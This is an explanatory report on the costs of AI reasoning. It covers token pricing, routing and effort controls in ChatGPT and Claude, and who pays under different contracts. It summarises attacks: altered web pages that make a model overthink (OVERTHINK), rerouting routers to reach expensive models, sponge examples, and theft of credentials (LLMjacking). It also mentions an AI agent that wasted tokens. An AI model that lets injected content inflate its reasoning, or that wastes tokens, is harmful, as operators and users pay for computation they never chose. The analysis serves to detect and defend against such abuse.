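# Driving up AI reasoning costs: how deployed systems can be made to overspend on computation, and how to detect it

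## Tokens, reasoning modes and what a long answer costs

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate working before answering. The working often improves results in mathematics, programming and science. It also costs money, because the companies that run these models usually charge software developers by the amount of text the model generates, including working the reader never sees. A two-line reply can therefore cost as much as a long essay, and anyone who can make a model reason for longer, or make a system pick a model that does, can increase someone else's bill.

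Some of this overspending happens without an attacker. In their survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that reasoning models may produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum such as 2+3. Attacks exploit the same tendency.

### Tokens, models and modes

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens of English come to about 75 words. Input tokens include the question and any instructions, documents and earlier conversation that the software sends with it. Output tokens are what the model generates. In a reasoning model, these include both reasoning tokens (the working) and answer tokens. The user usually sees only the answer, but the provider charges for both as output.

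Hidden reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per request, depending on the problem, according to OpenAI's guide for developers. Because the reasoning comes first, a request with a length limit may use all its tokens before the answer begins, and the customer then pays for a response with no visible text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) shows this with a small open model, Qwen3-8B. When total output was limited to 256 tokens, reasoning used all 256 on average, leaving none for the answer.

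Companies sell models in families, with a large, expensive model at the top and cheaper ones below. Many models also offer a choice of reasoning mode, which sets whether the model answers directly or reasons first, and for how long. An effort level is a graded version of this setting, for instance from low to max, that guides how much the model reasons without fixing a token count. Mode switching means choosing a reasoning mode or a model within the family for each request. A person or a router can make this choice. A router is a component that reads the request and sends it to a cheaper option (the weak model) or a more expensive one (the strong model).

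Four parties can be involved when a model's answer runs up costs. The provider runs the model and sells access to it. The operator builds a product on that model, such as a travel company's booking assistant, and pays for its use. The user types the question. A third party is anyone else who controls content or tools that the model reads or calls, such as the owner of a hotel website that the assistant consults. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) studies an attack that involves all four. A user with free or fixed-price access asks an ordinary question, the application fetches a page that an outsider has altered, and the operator pays the provider for the extra reasoning. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Whether the provider, operator or user bears the cost depends on whether the contract is a subscription or charges per token.

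### The cost of one request

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, use a simple first-order formula for what a request costs the provider:

$$C \approx \kappa \, (L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{reason}} + L_{\text{answer}})$$

Here each $L$ is a number of tokens, and $\kappa$ measures the computing time, memory and energy used per token. For hard problems, the middle term, which the user doesn't see, can be far larger than the other two.

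Suppose a provider charges $25 per million output tokens. Excluding input, an answer of 300 tokens, a little over 200 words, costs $0.0075. If the model first generates 20,000 reasoning tokens, the provider bills for 20,300 tokens, or $0.5075. That is about 68 times as much, and the user may see exactly the same text. An operator with 10,000 such requests a day would pay $5,075 when $75 might have been enough.

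The price is realistic. Anthropic's rate card has the same $25 figure for batch use of Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its most expensive models. The ratio of 68 would be the same at any price, but it leaves out the cost of the input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 1,000 input tokens and a 300-token answer costs $0.02 without reasoning and $0.82 with it, 41 times as much. The more text an application sends with each question, the smaller the relative increase, though the absolute increase stays at 80 cents.

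Research on attacks uses a related measure called the amplification ratio, which is the number of tokens generated divided by the number the attacker submitted. If the request in the first example had 100 input tokens, its ratio would be 3 without reasoning and 203 with it. An attacker who pays for input or faces a limit on its length wants a high ratio.

### Why generating costs more than reading

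Claude Fable 5.2's output price is five times its input price, and how the hardware works largely explains gaps like this. A model can process all the tokens of a request together because they are all available at the start, but it has to generate output one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each output token, the processor rereads the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) from memory. It also reads a cache of intermediate results for all the text so far, which grows with each token.

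Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SnowballCost*, turn this into a formula for generation time. The weights are the same size at every step, so reading them contributes an amount proportional to the output length $L$. The cache at step $t$ is proportional to $t$, and adding up the steps from 1 to $L$ gives something proportional to $L^2$. With a short prompt, the total is

$$T = cL + dL^2$$

where $c$ and $d$ depend on the model, the processors and the serving software. For a small model on four graphics processors (GPUs), they measured $c$ at 5.7 milliseconds and $d$ at 5.65 billionths of a second. So the linear formula for cost is not quite right, but the error is small at the lengths in the price example. Put 20,300 tokens into their equation and generation takes about 118 seconds, of which the growing cache accounts for a little over two. A 300-token answer takes 1.7 seconds. The squared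 term only catches up with the linear one at around a million tokens, where the measured time was 1.8 times what a straight line from 131,000 tokens would predict.

Providers reduce the cost by batching, or generating tokens for many requests in the same step so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. Each request still needs its own cache, so the saving shrinks as outputs get longer. In the same measurements, 64 simultaneous requests produced 42 times the output of a single request when each ran to about 2,000 tokens, but only 22.5 times at 32,000. If a provider charges a flat price per token, its revenue grows in proportion to length while its costs grow faster. Feng and colleagues derive a length beyond which the provider loses money on the request.

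### Delays for other users

Long outputs can also delay other people's requests. On a server that handles one request at a time, a short question that arrives behind a long one waits until the long one is finished, which engineers call head-of-line blocking. Modern serving software mostly avoids this by letting new requests join the running batch at the next token, as *Clairvoyant* (2026), a paper on request scheduling, explains. But every request in the batch needs memory for a cache, so when a few long requests fill the memory, new ones have to wait. *NELSSA* (2026), which proposes special hardware for mixed traffic, shows this on a single GPU, where the batch shrinks to one request in the worst case.

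Kumar and colleagues list delay to other users among the harms of an attack, but direct measurements suggest the delay is often small. Feng and colleagues sent about 900 requests to an eight-GPU server over 15 minutes and forced nine of them to run to roughly 100,000 tokens or more. The median time for a normal request to finish rose from 11.3 to 11.7 seconds. Requests that arrived in the last three minutes, when the long responses had built up large caches, took 17.6 seconds. *Late but Valuable* (2026) similarly reports that background reasoning requests barely delayed fast answers on one GPU handling up to 56 requests at once.

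The provider fared much worse than the other users. In Feng and colleagues' test, the nine long requests kept the server busy for 8,700 seconds (almost two and a half hours) after the last normal request had finished, and during that time the server produced less than a third as many tokens per second as before. These tests used single servers with memory to spare for normal traffic, so the results don't rule out serious delays on a service already near its limit. They do suggest that long requests raise the provider's costs more reliably than they delay other users.

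### From hash tables to hidden reasoning

The idea of attacking a system with the inputs that take it longest to process is older than language models. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, pointed out that programmers choose many common methods for their average speed, although the worst case is far slower. Their main example was the hash table, which stores items in numbered buckets so that a program can find any item almost at once. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program has to search through all of them each time. This practically never happens by chance, but someone who knows the rule for assigning buckets can choose items that make it happen. With such inputs, a task in the programming language Perl that should have taken two seconds took almost two hours.

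*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to neural networks. A sponge example is an input that maximises a network's energy use or running time. The attack works because inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computation. An odd string of characters, for instance, may break into many more tokens than ordinary words do, or lead to a longer output. On language models, sponge examples often raised energy use and delay by a factor of 30. Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, a 50-character input raised the response time from one millisecond to six seconds. Later attacks on translation systems, which Zhang and colleagues trace in their survey, aimed to delay the signal that ends a sentence, so that the model keeps generating until it reaches its maximum length.

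Denial of wallet, an attack that originated in cloud computing, aims to make a service too expensive to run rather than to crash it. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined it for serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a developer's functions on demand, adds machines automatically as traffic grows, and bills for running time. A flood of requests that would once have crashed a website is now served, and the owner is billed for it. Kelly and colleagues also describe a slow "leech" attack that triggers functions at an unremarkable rate for months. They credit a report by the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, with one of the earliest uses of the phrase, and in 2021 they knew of no publicly recorded attack. OWASP now has a category for the language-model version, "Unbounded Consumption".

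In the serverless attack, the bill grows mainly with the number of calls and how long each one runs. With reasoning models, the amount of computation also depends on the model's estimate of how hard the input is. An attacker may therefore need only an ordinary, readable problem, rather than a flaw in a data structure or strings of nonsense. The model's estimate is also a poor match for a person's. Kumar and colleagues found that three reasoning models used an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 21,080 on a simple logic puzzle. The answer can also stay correct as the cost rises, whereas earlier slowdown attacks often spoiled the output, which gave the victim a reason to investigate.

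### Three ways to raise the bill

Someone who wants a request to cost more can switch the mode, lengthen the reasoning within a mode, or misreport the count.

Switching the mode means sending a request to a reasoning mode when it would otherwise have got a direct answer, or to the strong model when the weak one would have been enough. In the worked example, this accounts for the entire increase from $0.0075 to $0.5075. Moving to a more expensive model also raises the price of each token, including input tokens. Where a router chooses before generation starts, the attacker only has to influence that one decision.

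Lengthening the reasoning increases the number of tokens without changing the mode or the price per token. At $25 per million tokens, going from 20,000 reasoning tokens to 40,000 adds 50 cents. Users can try to do this through their questions, third parties through content the model reads, and anyone who trains or modifies the model through its weights. Lengthening is harder to distinguish from switching modes in systems where a single model controls whether and how long it reasons, because not reasoning is then equivalent to a reasoning length of zero.

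Overstating the token count requires no extra computation. If the model generates 20,000 reasoning tokens and the customer is billed for 30,000, the customer pays 25 cents too much. Only a party that controls the token count can do this, normally the provider or a reseller. It is possible because the reasoning is hidden. Kumar and colleagues observe that users cannot directly see how much reasoning took place, and in some cases developers can't either. A provider could also have the model generate useless filler, which the customer would pay for even though the count is accurate. The term "token inflation" covers both practices.

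## How a deployed system decides to reason longer

In the earlier price example, turning on reasoning made the same answer cost 68 times as much, so it matters who or what makes that choice. The decision can come from the user, a setting the operator sends with each request, the model itself, or a router. Many products combine these. For instance, a developer who uses Anthropic's Claude models sets an effort level, and the model then decides how much to reason about each request within that level.

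### Four places for the decision

The simplest method is to let the user choose with a menu or button. The text of the question doesn't affect the choice, so outsiders have little influence over it. Most people don't change the setting, which gives the company that designs the menu a great deal of influence. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users had to select a reasoning model by hand. On a given day, 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used one, according to a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. A choice can also carry over to later questions. When ChatGPT gained a control for thinking time in September 2025, it kept the user's last setting until the user changed it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

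Operators usually control reasoning through a field in the request that their software sends to the provider. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three forms of this control. Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5 have an on/off switch, OpenAI's gpt-oss has low, medium and high effort levels, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS accepts a maximum number of reasoning tokens. Users can change the field only if the operator's product passes on their choice, and a web page that the model reads can't change it. The provider decides what happens when the field is empty.

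If the model decides how much reasoning a request needs, its decision can depend on everything in the request, including the operator's instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation, and any documents or tool results. Anyone who writes part of that text, including a third party, may influence how much the model reasons. The model can also make this decision many times in one task. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude can reason again between tool calls, after evaluating each result.

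A router chooses which model will handle a request before that model starts, usually based on the request's text and sometimes on the state of the account. Users can influence the choice through their wording, and so can attackers who work out what the router responds to. The operator sets the threshold for using the strong model, and lowering it sends more traffic there. If the router learns from use, past users' behaviour also affects later decisions.

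### Three ways to automate the choice

HRBench is a benchmark for comparing automatic methods, which researchers had previously tested on different models and problems. Ning and colleagues tested them on six models, with 2 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, using five sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. They divide the methods into three families.

In prompt-based switching, the prompt includes an instruction to assess the problem's difficulty and reason accordingly, all in one pass. Routing takes two steps, and in the simplest version the model acts as its own router. It first classifies the problem with reasoning off or at low effort, using at most 256 tokens, and a second call then solves the problem in the chosen mode. Mid-answer switching, which Ning and colleagues call speculative, starts with a direct answer and moves to reasoning if the output shows signs of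 uncertainty. One version looks for hesitant phrases from a list of 55. Another measures entropy, which is high when probability is spread across many possible next tokens.

The results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over the five sets, were as follows.

| Method | Correct answers | Output tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 40.9% | 16,400 |
| Never reason | 42.4% | 5,500 |
| Prompt-based | 47.6% | 12,400 |
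| Routed | 44.1% | 14,300 |
| Mid-answer, by hesitant phrases | 44.3% | 18,200 |
| Mid-answer, by entropy | 45.8% | 21,200 |

Both mid-answer methods used more tokens than always reasoning, because the first attempt uses tokens even when the model goes on to reason. They did best on programming problems. Routing saved only 13%. The router sent about 60% of the easier mathematics problems to the direct mode but kept most of the harder sets, which use the most tokens, in the reasoning mode.

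Never reasoning had a higher average score than always reasoning, but the results differed by subject. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, always reasoning scored 70% against 53%. It did worse on both programming sets, so a system that reasons more can cost more and get more answers wrong.

Prompt-based switching raised accuracy and reduced token use on only two of the six models, Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi-K2.5, although Ning and colleagues describe it as a "win-win". On the smallest model the instruction increased token use, and on gpt-oss-20B it cut tokens from 19,700 to 4,000 but also reduced accuracy from 36.4% to 32.9%. Routing saved tokens more reliably, using fewer than constant reasoning on all six models. It also gained the most from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards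 for good results. After this training, the router version of Qwen3.5-9B used 65% fewer tokens than before, compared with 31% for the prompt-based version and 23% for the mid-answer one.

These methods can also fail in different ways. A router that misjudges a request makes one mistake, which the operator can find by comparing the request with the mode the router chose. A mid-answer switch starts in the mode that uses less computation and can only switch to the one that uses more, so any input that leaves the model uncertain is likely to increase computation. HRBench tests single questions, so it doesn't measure how small errors of judgement could add up in an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps.

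### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI brought routing to a mass audience on 7 August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. GPT-5 combined a fast model that answered most questions, a slower one that reasoned about harder problems, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) lists the router's signals as the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and the user's explicit intent, such as a request to think hard. Paying users could make sure they got reasoning by typing such a request or by selecting it from the menu.

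OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. Cost isn't on either list, although smaller versions of both models took over once users reached their usage limits. The router served ChatGPT users. OpenAI offered developers direct access to the reasoning models, so their bills didn't depend on the router's decisions.

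The day after GPT-5 launched, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of service for part of the previous day, which made the model seem "way dumber" (post preserved in Willison, 2025). He promised to change the decision boundary, be more open about which model was answering, and make it easier to trigger reasoning by hand. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for some paying users after an outcry. By 12 August, users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, although OpenAI expected most of them to want Auto.

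Even in that first week, the router greatly increased the use of reasoning. On 10 August Altman said that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These are shares of people, not of requests or tokens, and they cover only the first few days, when curiosity about a new product may have raised them. Still, a more than sevenfold increase among free users, most of whom had never touched the menu, shows how much the default matters.

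In September 2025 OpenAI began testing another routing signal. When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, the system might move it to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such cases. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the routing happened message by message and that any switch was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). A router may therefore send a request to a more expensive model for reasons other than the request's difficulty.

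On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to Go, its low-cost plan, to a reasoning model. They got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching. OpenAI's release note said the change was "to maximize choice". But a person familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router, which did the switching, had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The article also says OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that the router might return for free users once the technology improved.

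Cost is the other likely motive. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes the change as a way to save money that OpenAI expected few people to notice. That account is an inference from the economics, and the explanation about daily users rests on one unnamed source, so it's hard to say how much each motive mattered. The two may well have reinforced each other. Free users pay nothing for a message, so each extra switch to reasoning cost OpenAI money, and if the delay also drove people away, OpenAI had little reason to keep paying for it.

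### ChatGPT's controls in late 2026

For paying users, automatic switching lasted longer, but in March 2026 OpenAI moved it from the main menu to a settings panel. Under GPT-5.5, ChatGPT could still move a request from Instant, the fast mode, to Thinking, the reasoning mode. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, as it stood in June 2026, adds that these automatic switches did not count towards the limit on manually selected Thinking messages. Users might not notice a switch, because ChatGPT didn't always show a trace when the reasoning was brief.

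In August 2026, OpenAI changed the design again by adding a slider that lets Plus and Pro users choose how much the model reasons (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). The same model now gave these users both instant answers and longer reasoning, a year after OpenAI had announced plans to combine the parts of GPT-5. Free users got a smaller model, Luna, and a Think button for harder questions. The Decoder pointed out at the time that the button makes Luna reason for longer and doesn't switch to a stronger model.

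By late November 2026, the controls differed by plan. The middle column below is based on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and the last column also draws on OpenAI's separate help pages for organisations. In ascending order, the levels are Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Pro uses a different, more expensive model.

| Plan | What the user can select | Automatic reasoning under Instant |
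|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Think button | Withdrawn in December 2025 |
| Plus | Instant, Medium, High | No setting for it on the web |
| Pro | All levels | No setting for it on the web |
| Business | All levels | Yes, with a setting to manage it |
| Enterprise and Edu | Levels the administrator allows | No, except in workspaces set up for medical routing |

Business customers have the most reason to monitor automatic reasoning. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, from late October 2026, ChatGPT can add reasoning by itself while Instant is selected, and this may use up the user's reasoning allowance. A setting called "Higher intelligence" controls this behaviour. Under the earlier GPT-5.5 rule, an automatic switch didn't count towards the user's manual limit, and OpenAI absorbed the extra computation. Under the Business rule, an employee who always selects Instant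 can still run down an allowance. Once an included limit is reached, eligible use can continue on credits the employer has bought, if spending controls permit it, so the company might eventually pay for reasoning that nobody there chose. OpenAI doesn't say how often automatic reasoning occurs.

OpenAI made the opposite change for enterprise customers. In most of their workspaces, Instant no longer switches to a higher level automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. Some of these customers pay by the token, even for Instant messages, so an automatic switch would increase their bills, though OpenAI doesn't give this as the reason for the change. Older models may still route requests automatically for safety or personal finance features.

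ChatGPT can also still switch automatically to less reasoning. When a subscriber to the $200 Pro plan reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT moves to an older model at the Medium level. This switch depends only on the remaining allowance, not on the question.

### Claude's adaptive thinking

With Anthropic's adaptive thinking, Claude decides for each request whether to reason and for how long, so a single conversation can include turns with and without reasoning. It may answer a simple factual question directly but spend a long time on a difficult programming bug.

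Developers can guide how much Claude reasons by setting one of five effort levels. At low effort, the model skips reasoning on simple tasks. At high effort, it reasons on most requests that would benefit. At max effort, it has no constraint on reasoning length. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance" because no level guarantees that the model will reason. Only a separate cap on total output sets a firm limit.

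The amount of reasoning also varies within a task. When Claude uses tools, it usually does most of its reasoning in the first request after a new user message, and it may do none in later requests that only process results, even at max effort. Reasoning per request tends to fall as a conversation gets longer, so an operator who estimates costs from short test conversations may get the average per request wrong.

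Prompt wording also affects how long a model reasons. An operator can add a sentence to the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request) to encourage reasoning, or to discourage it unless a problem has several steps. A similar sentence at the end of a user message affects only that turn. Anthropic presents this as a convenience for developers, whose software might request more reasoning when an agent plans and less when it confirms something routine. But an operator's customers also write user messages, so they can ask for more reasoning too unless the operator filters what they send, and the effort level won't necessarily stop them.

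Asking Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2 for a direct answer doesn't reliably reduce reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, such a request failed to stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort and above. Anthropic mentions no similar limitation for requests to think harder. To reduce reasoning, it advises developers to lower the effort level first, change the prompt's wording only if that isn't enough, and then measure the effect on a sample of their own traffic.

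Changing the effort level partway through a conversation can add to the cost. Providers store their processing of earlier text in a prompt cache and charge less when a later request reuses it. Claude's effort level is part of the prompt, so changing it can make the stored processing unusable. In Anthropic's example, the second request reads 3,546 tokens from the cache. The third lowers the effort from medium to low, and the system has to process and store all 3,546 again. On some models, developers can avoid this with a beta feature that changes the effort for individual messages.

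### When a default changes

An operator can also start paying for reasoning just by changing the model name in a request. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells access to Claude, and its *Adaptive thinking* warns customers who move from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 about this. If a request leaves out the field that controls thinking, Sonnet 4.6 answers without reasoning, but Sonnet 5 uses adaptive thinking and the customer pays for the reasoning.

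To avoid this, the customer has to disable thinking explicitly, because leaving the field out selects adaptive thinking. Setting a small or zero token budget, an older way to limit reasoning, now produces an error. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reject any request that tries to disable thinking, so the effort level is the main control left. AWS also advises customers to review their output caps, because reasoning counts towards them.

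How much the bill rises depends on how often the model reasons, which Anthropic and AWS describe differently. Anthropic says that at high effort Claude reasons on most requests that benefit from it. AWS lists high effort as the default and tells customers to expect reasoning almost always at that level. In a sample response with a short answer in Anthropic's documentation, 312 of the 348 output tokens are reasoning. Output charges for an application that used to generate only the other 36 tokens would rise almost tenfold.

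A change of default can also reduce reasoning. When OpenAI introduced a thinking-time control in September 2025, it made Standard, rather than the longer Extended setting, the default for Plus subscribers, after complaints that answers took too long. Most users would have noticed only faster replies. By contrast, an operator may not notice the Sonnet change until the invoice arrives, especially if the product never displays the reasoning.

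### Reasoning with the switch off

Even an explicit instruction not to reason may only partly work. Many companies now train a single model to answer either with or without reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gemini, gpt-oss, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the examples, and tests how well Qwen3-8B keeps the two modes separate on problems from the 2024 AIME.

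| Model and mode | Correct answers | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 63% | 11,394 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 24% | 4,062 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no reasoning mode | 7% | 1,729 |

Turning reasoning off cut Qwen3-8B's output by almost two-thirds, but it still generated more than twice as much text as the older model. Its reasoning section was empty, but the model reasoned in its answer instead. It sometimes corrected itself there with words such as "wait", which never appeared in the older model's answers.

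Wang and colleagues also had another model judge the answers that three Qwen3 models gave with reasoning off, and it classified 92% to 100% of them as containing reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the sample problem in their paper includes an instruction to reason step by step, so some of the visible working just follows that instruction. The comparison with Qwen2.5 is also limited because the two models differ in more than their modes.

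In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained versions of the same base model on reasoning examples, on direct answers, or on a mixture of both. On MATH500, a set of 500 school-level problems, the mixed version used 2,971 tokens per problem with reasoning off, while the version trained only on direct answers used 430. The gap was much smaller on the harder AIME problems, where the two versions used 854 and 583 tokens. Training on both modes therefore causes some reasoning to leak into answers when reasoning is off, but the amount varies a lot with the task.

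The newer Qwen3.5-9B also keeps reasoning when reasoning is turned off. In HRBench, it averaged 12,800 tokens on the 2025 AIME problems with reasoning off, more than half of the 23,100 it used with reasoning on. Turning reasoning off reduced token use much more in other models. Across all five sets of problems, gpt-oss-20B went from 19,700 tokens to about 800, and Seed-OSS-36B from 13,500 to 915. Their accuracy also fell, from 36.4% to 24.5% and from 51.5% to 27.0% respectively, so some of the leaked reasoning is probably useful. In the training experiment, too, the mixed version solved 77% of the MATH500 problems with reasoning off, compared with 53% for the version trained only on direct answers.

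The operator pays for the leaked working, but a count of reasoning tokens would not include it because it appears in the answer. Wang and colleagues found that changes in training can reduce this leakage. The most useful were more training data, a somewhat larger share of direct answers, different questions for the two modes, and teaching the model to reason before teaching it to switch. Together these cut the average output with reasoning off from 1,085 tokens to 585 on MATH500 without lowering accuracy. Only someone who trains the model can make these changes, so an operator who buys access to a finished model has to measure its token use with reasoning off and budget for that.

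## Who pays for extra reasoning, who gains, and recorded losses

When a model reasons even with reasoning turned off, an operator who pays by the token pays for the extra reasoning. If a ChatGPT subscriber gets the same long answer, the subscriber's bill stays the same and OpenAI bears the cost. The contract determines who loses money when a model reasons for longer, and it affects who has a motive to make the model do so.

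### Five kinds of contract

In the last two arrangements below, an operator buys tokens from a provider and sells its own customers a product that uses them.

| Contract | Who bears the cost of one more reasoning token | Who could profit from causing it |
|---|---|---|
| Free tier | The company that offers it | Users who want better answers for nothing, including people with several accounts; competitors |
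| Flat subscription | The provider, until the user reaches the allowance | Heavy users; people who share or resell an account |
| Per-token access | The account holder, usually an operator | The provider; thieves who have the account's credentials; the operator's competitors |
| Product resold at a fixed price | The operator | Users who get the strong model for less than it costs; the provider; competitors |
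| Product resold at a markup | The operator's customer | The operator and the provider |

If a model generates 10,000 extra reasoning tokens at $25 per million, the operator owes the provider another 25 cents. An operator who charges customers a fixed price loses that amount. An operator who passes the charge on with a 20% markup bills the customer 30 cents and makes a five-cent profit.

When a provider serves free users or subscribers itself, it loses only the cost of the computing, which is normally below the list price, and the user may see no charge at all. *RevengeBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which models try to work out a program's game strategy by experimenting with it. Running GPT-5.5 on it through OpenAI's per-token service cost $554. Running it through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cost $5 at low effort and nothing at high effort, because Codex has bundled pricing. The Codex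 runs used the fewest tokens in the comparison, but OpenAI still had to supply the computing for at least 38 million tokens.

### Why flat pricing favours less reasoning

A provider that charges a flat fee earns the same amount however long the model reasons, so each extra token reduces its profit. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and computing costs the provider $5 per million tokens, the provider keeps $15 after one million tokens and nothing after four million. If a developer bought those four million tokens at $25 per million, the provider would take in $100 and spend $20. The provider therefore has a reason to shorten reasoning for the subscriber and lengthen it for the developer, even if both use the same model.

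The provider can reduce reasoning by lowering the default effort level or by setting a router to use the strong model less often. OpenAI's decision in December 2025 to stop switching free and Go users to a reasoning model fits an incentive to reduce reasoning. Its later decision to end most automatic switching for enterprise customers fits less well, because some of those customers pay by the token and the extra reasoning would have brought in revenue. Providers also risk losing subscribers who get worse answers and businesses that get unexpectedly large invoices.

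A provider that charges per token could also profit from reasoning the customer didn't need. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) measures the overcharge when a provider works through a question more times than necessary.

### Arbitrage

An operator who charges a fixed price may attract users who want expensive reasoning at a discount. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, call this arbitrage. An application charges $X$ per query, while using the strong model directly costs $Y$, which is more than $X$. The low price makes sense because a router sends most queries to the weak model. A user who always reaches the strong model gains

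$$Y - X$$

on every query, compared with buying the same answers directly. If the operator pays the same price $Y$ for the strong model, it loses the same amount.

Suppose the application charges 5 cents per query, and each query costs the operator 1 cent on the weak model or 50 cents on the strong one. If 5% of queries go to the strong model, the average cost is 3.45 cents and the operator makes 1.55 cents per query. A user who always gets the strong model gains 45 cents each time at the operator's expense. The operator needs about 29 ordinary queries to make up for each of these, so it makes no profit if one query in 30 comes from such users.

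The user gains only if they would otherwise have paid for the strong model. The gain also depends on the quality of the answers, since, as Shafran and colleagues note, a trick that fools the router but spoils the response is no use to the user. The operator loses money whether or not the user gains. An honest customer who asks only hard questions costs the operator the same 45 cents per query, so a fixed price is risky even without an attack.

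The price gap in this example is within the range researchers have measured. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per query as other models. They also made far fewer errors, so someone might want to use them without paying the full price.

### Sabotage and rewards for high use

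Someone who wants to harm a competitor doesn't need useful answers. Shafran and colleagues treat raising a victim's costs as a separate goal from arbitrage and compare it to a denial-of-service attack. How well it works depends on what the attacker has to pay. At 50.75 cents per request, as in the earlier price example, 10,000 requests to a rival's free chatbot would cost the rival $5,075 and the attacker very little. If the chatbot charged 5 cents per request, the attacker would spend $500 to cause the rival a net loss of about $4,575.

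With a 20% markup, the plan fails because the attacker would pay $6,090 for the same requests and the rival would make a profit of $1,015. A third party could still harm the rival by altering a web page that its product reads. The rival's customers would then pay the extra charges, and they might blame the product and leave.

Employees can also have reasons to increase their company's AI bill. In 2026, people began to call using as much AI as possible "tokenmaxxing". *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Maxio, a software company in Atlanta, has an internal leaderboard of AI spending. An employee who wants to rank highly on a list like that could choose a more expensive model or a higher effort level for work that doesn't need it, at the employer's expense.

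The cost of such rewards is harder to estimate. Lichtenberg writes that Uber reportedly used up its 2026 AI coding budget within four months, and that Amazon reportedly spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff access without usage caps. Neither figure separates useful work from waste, and the lack of caps at Amazon may explain more of its spending than any ranking does. The spread of agents is another explanation. The article cites an estimate by Gartner, a research firm, that an agent needs between 5 and 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot exchange.

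### Stolen access

The largest recorded losses to criminals come from LLMjacking, the use of someone else's cloud-hosted language models without permission, usually with stolen credentials. Sysdig, the security company that coined the term, dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024. The thief often needs only an API key, a string of characters that software sends with each request to show which account to charge.

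Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes several such thefts that Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, responded to in 2026. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off access, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026).

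Google's investigators also found signs that thieves prefer expensive models. One thief signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements, selected premium models and sent them large volumes of requests, according to the Google report as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. The thief also checked the victims' billing pages to track the financial effect. Another group tried to create more keys and turn on more services in its victims' accounts, and quickly ran up over $100,000.

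Many thieves resell the access. Google describes a division of labour between those who break in and "LLM Mixers", who pool stolen credentials, measure each buyer's usage, and sell access to other criminals. The reseller pays nothing for tokens, so almost any price is profitable. A reseller charging a fifth of the list price could make $200,000 from usage that costs the victim $1 million.

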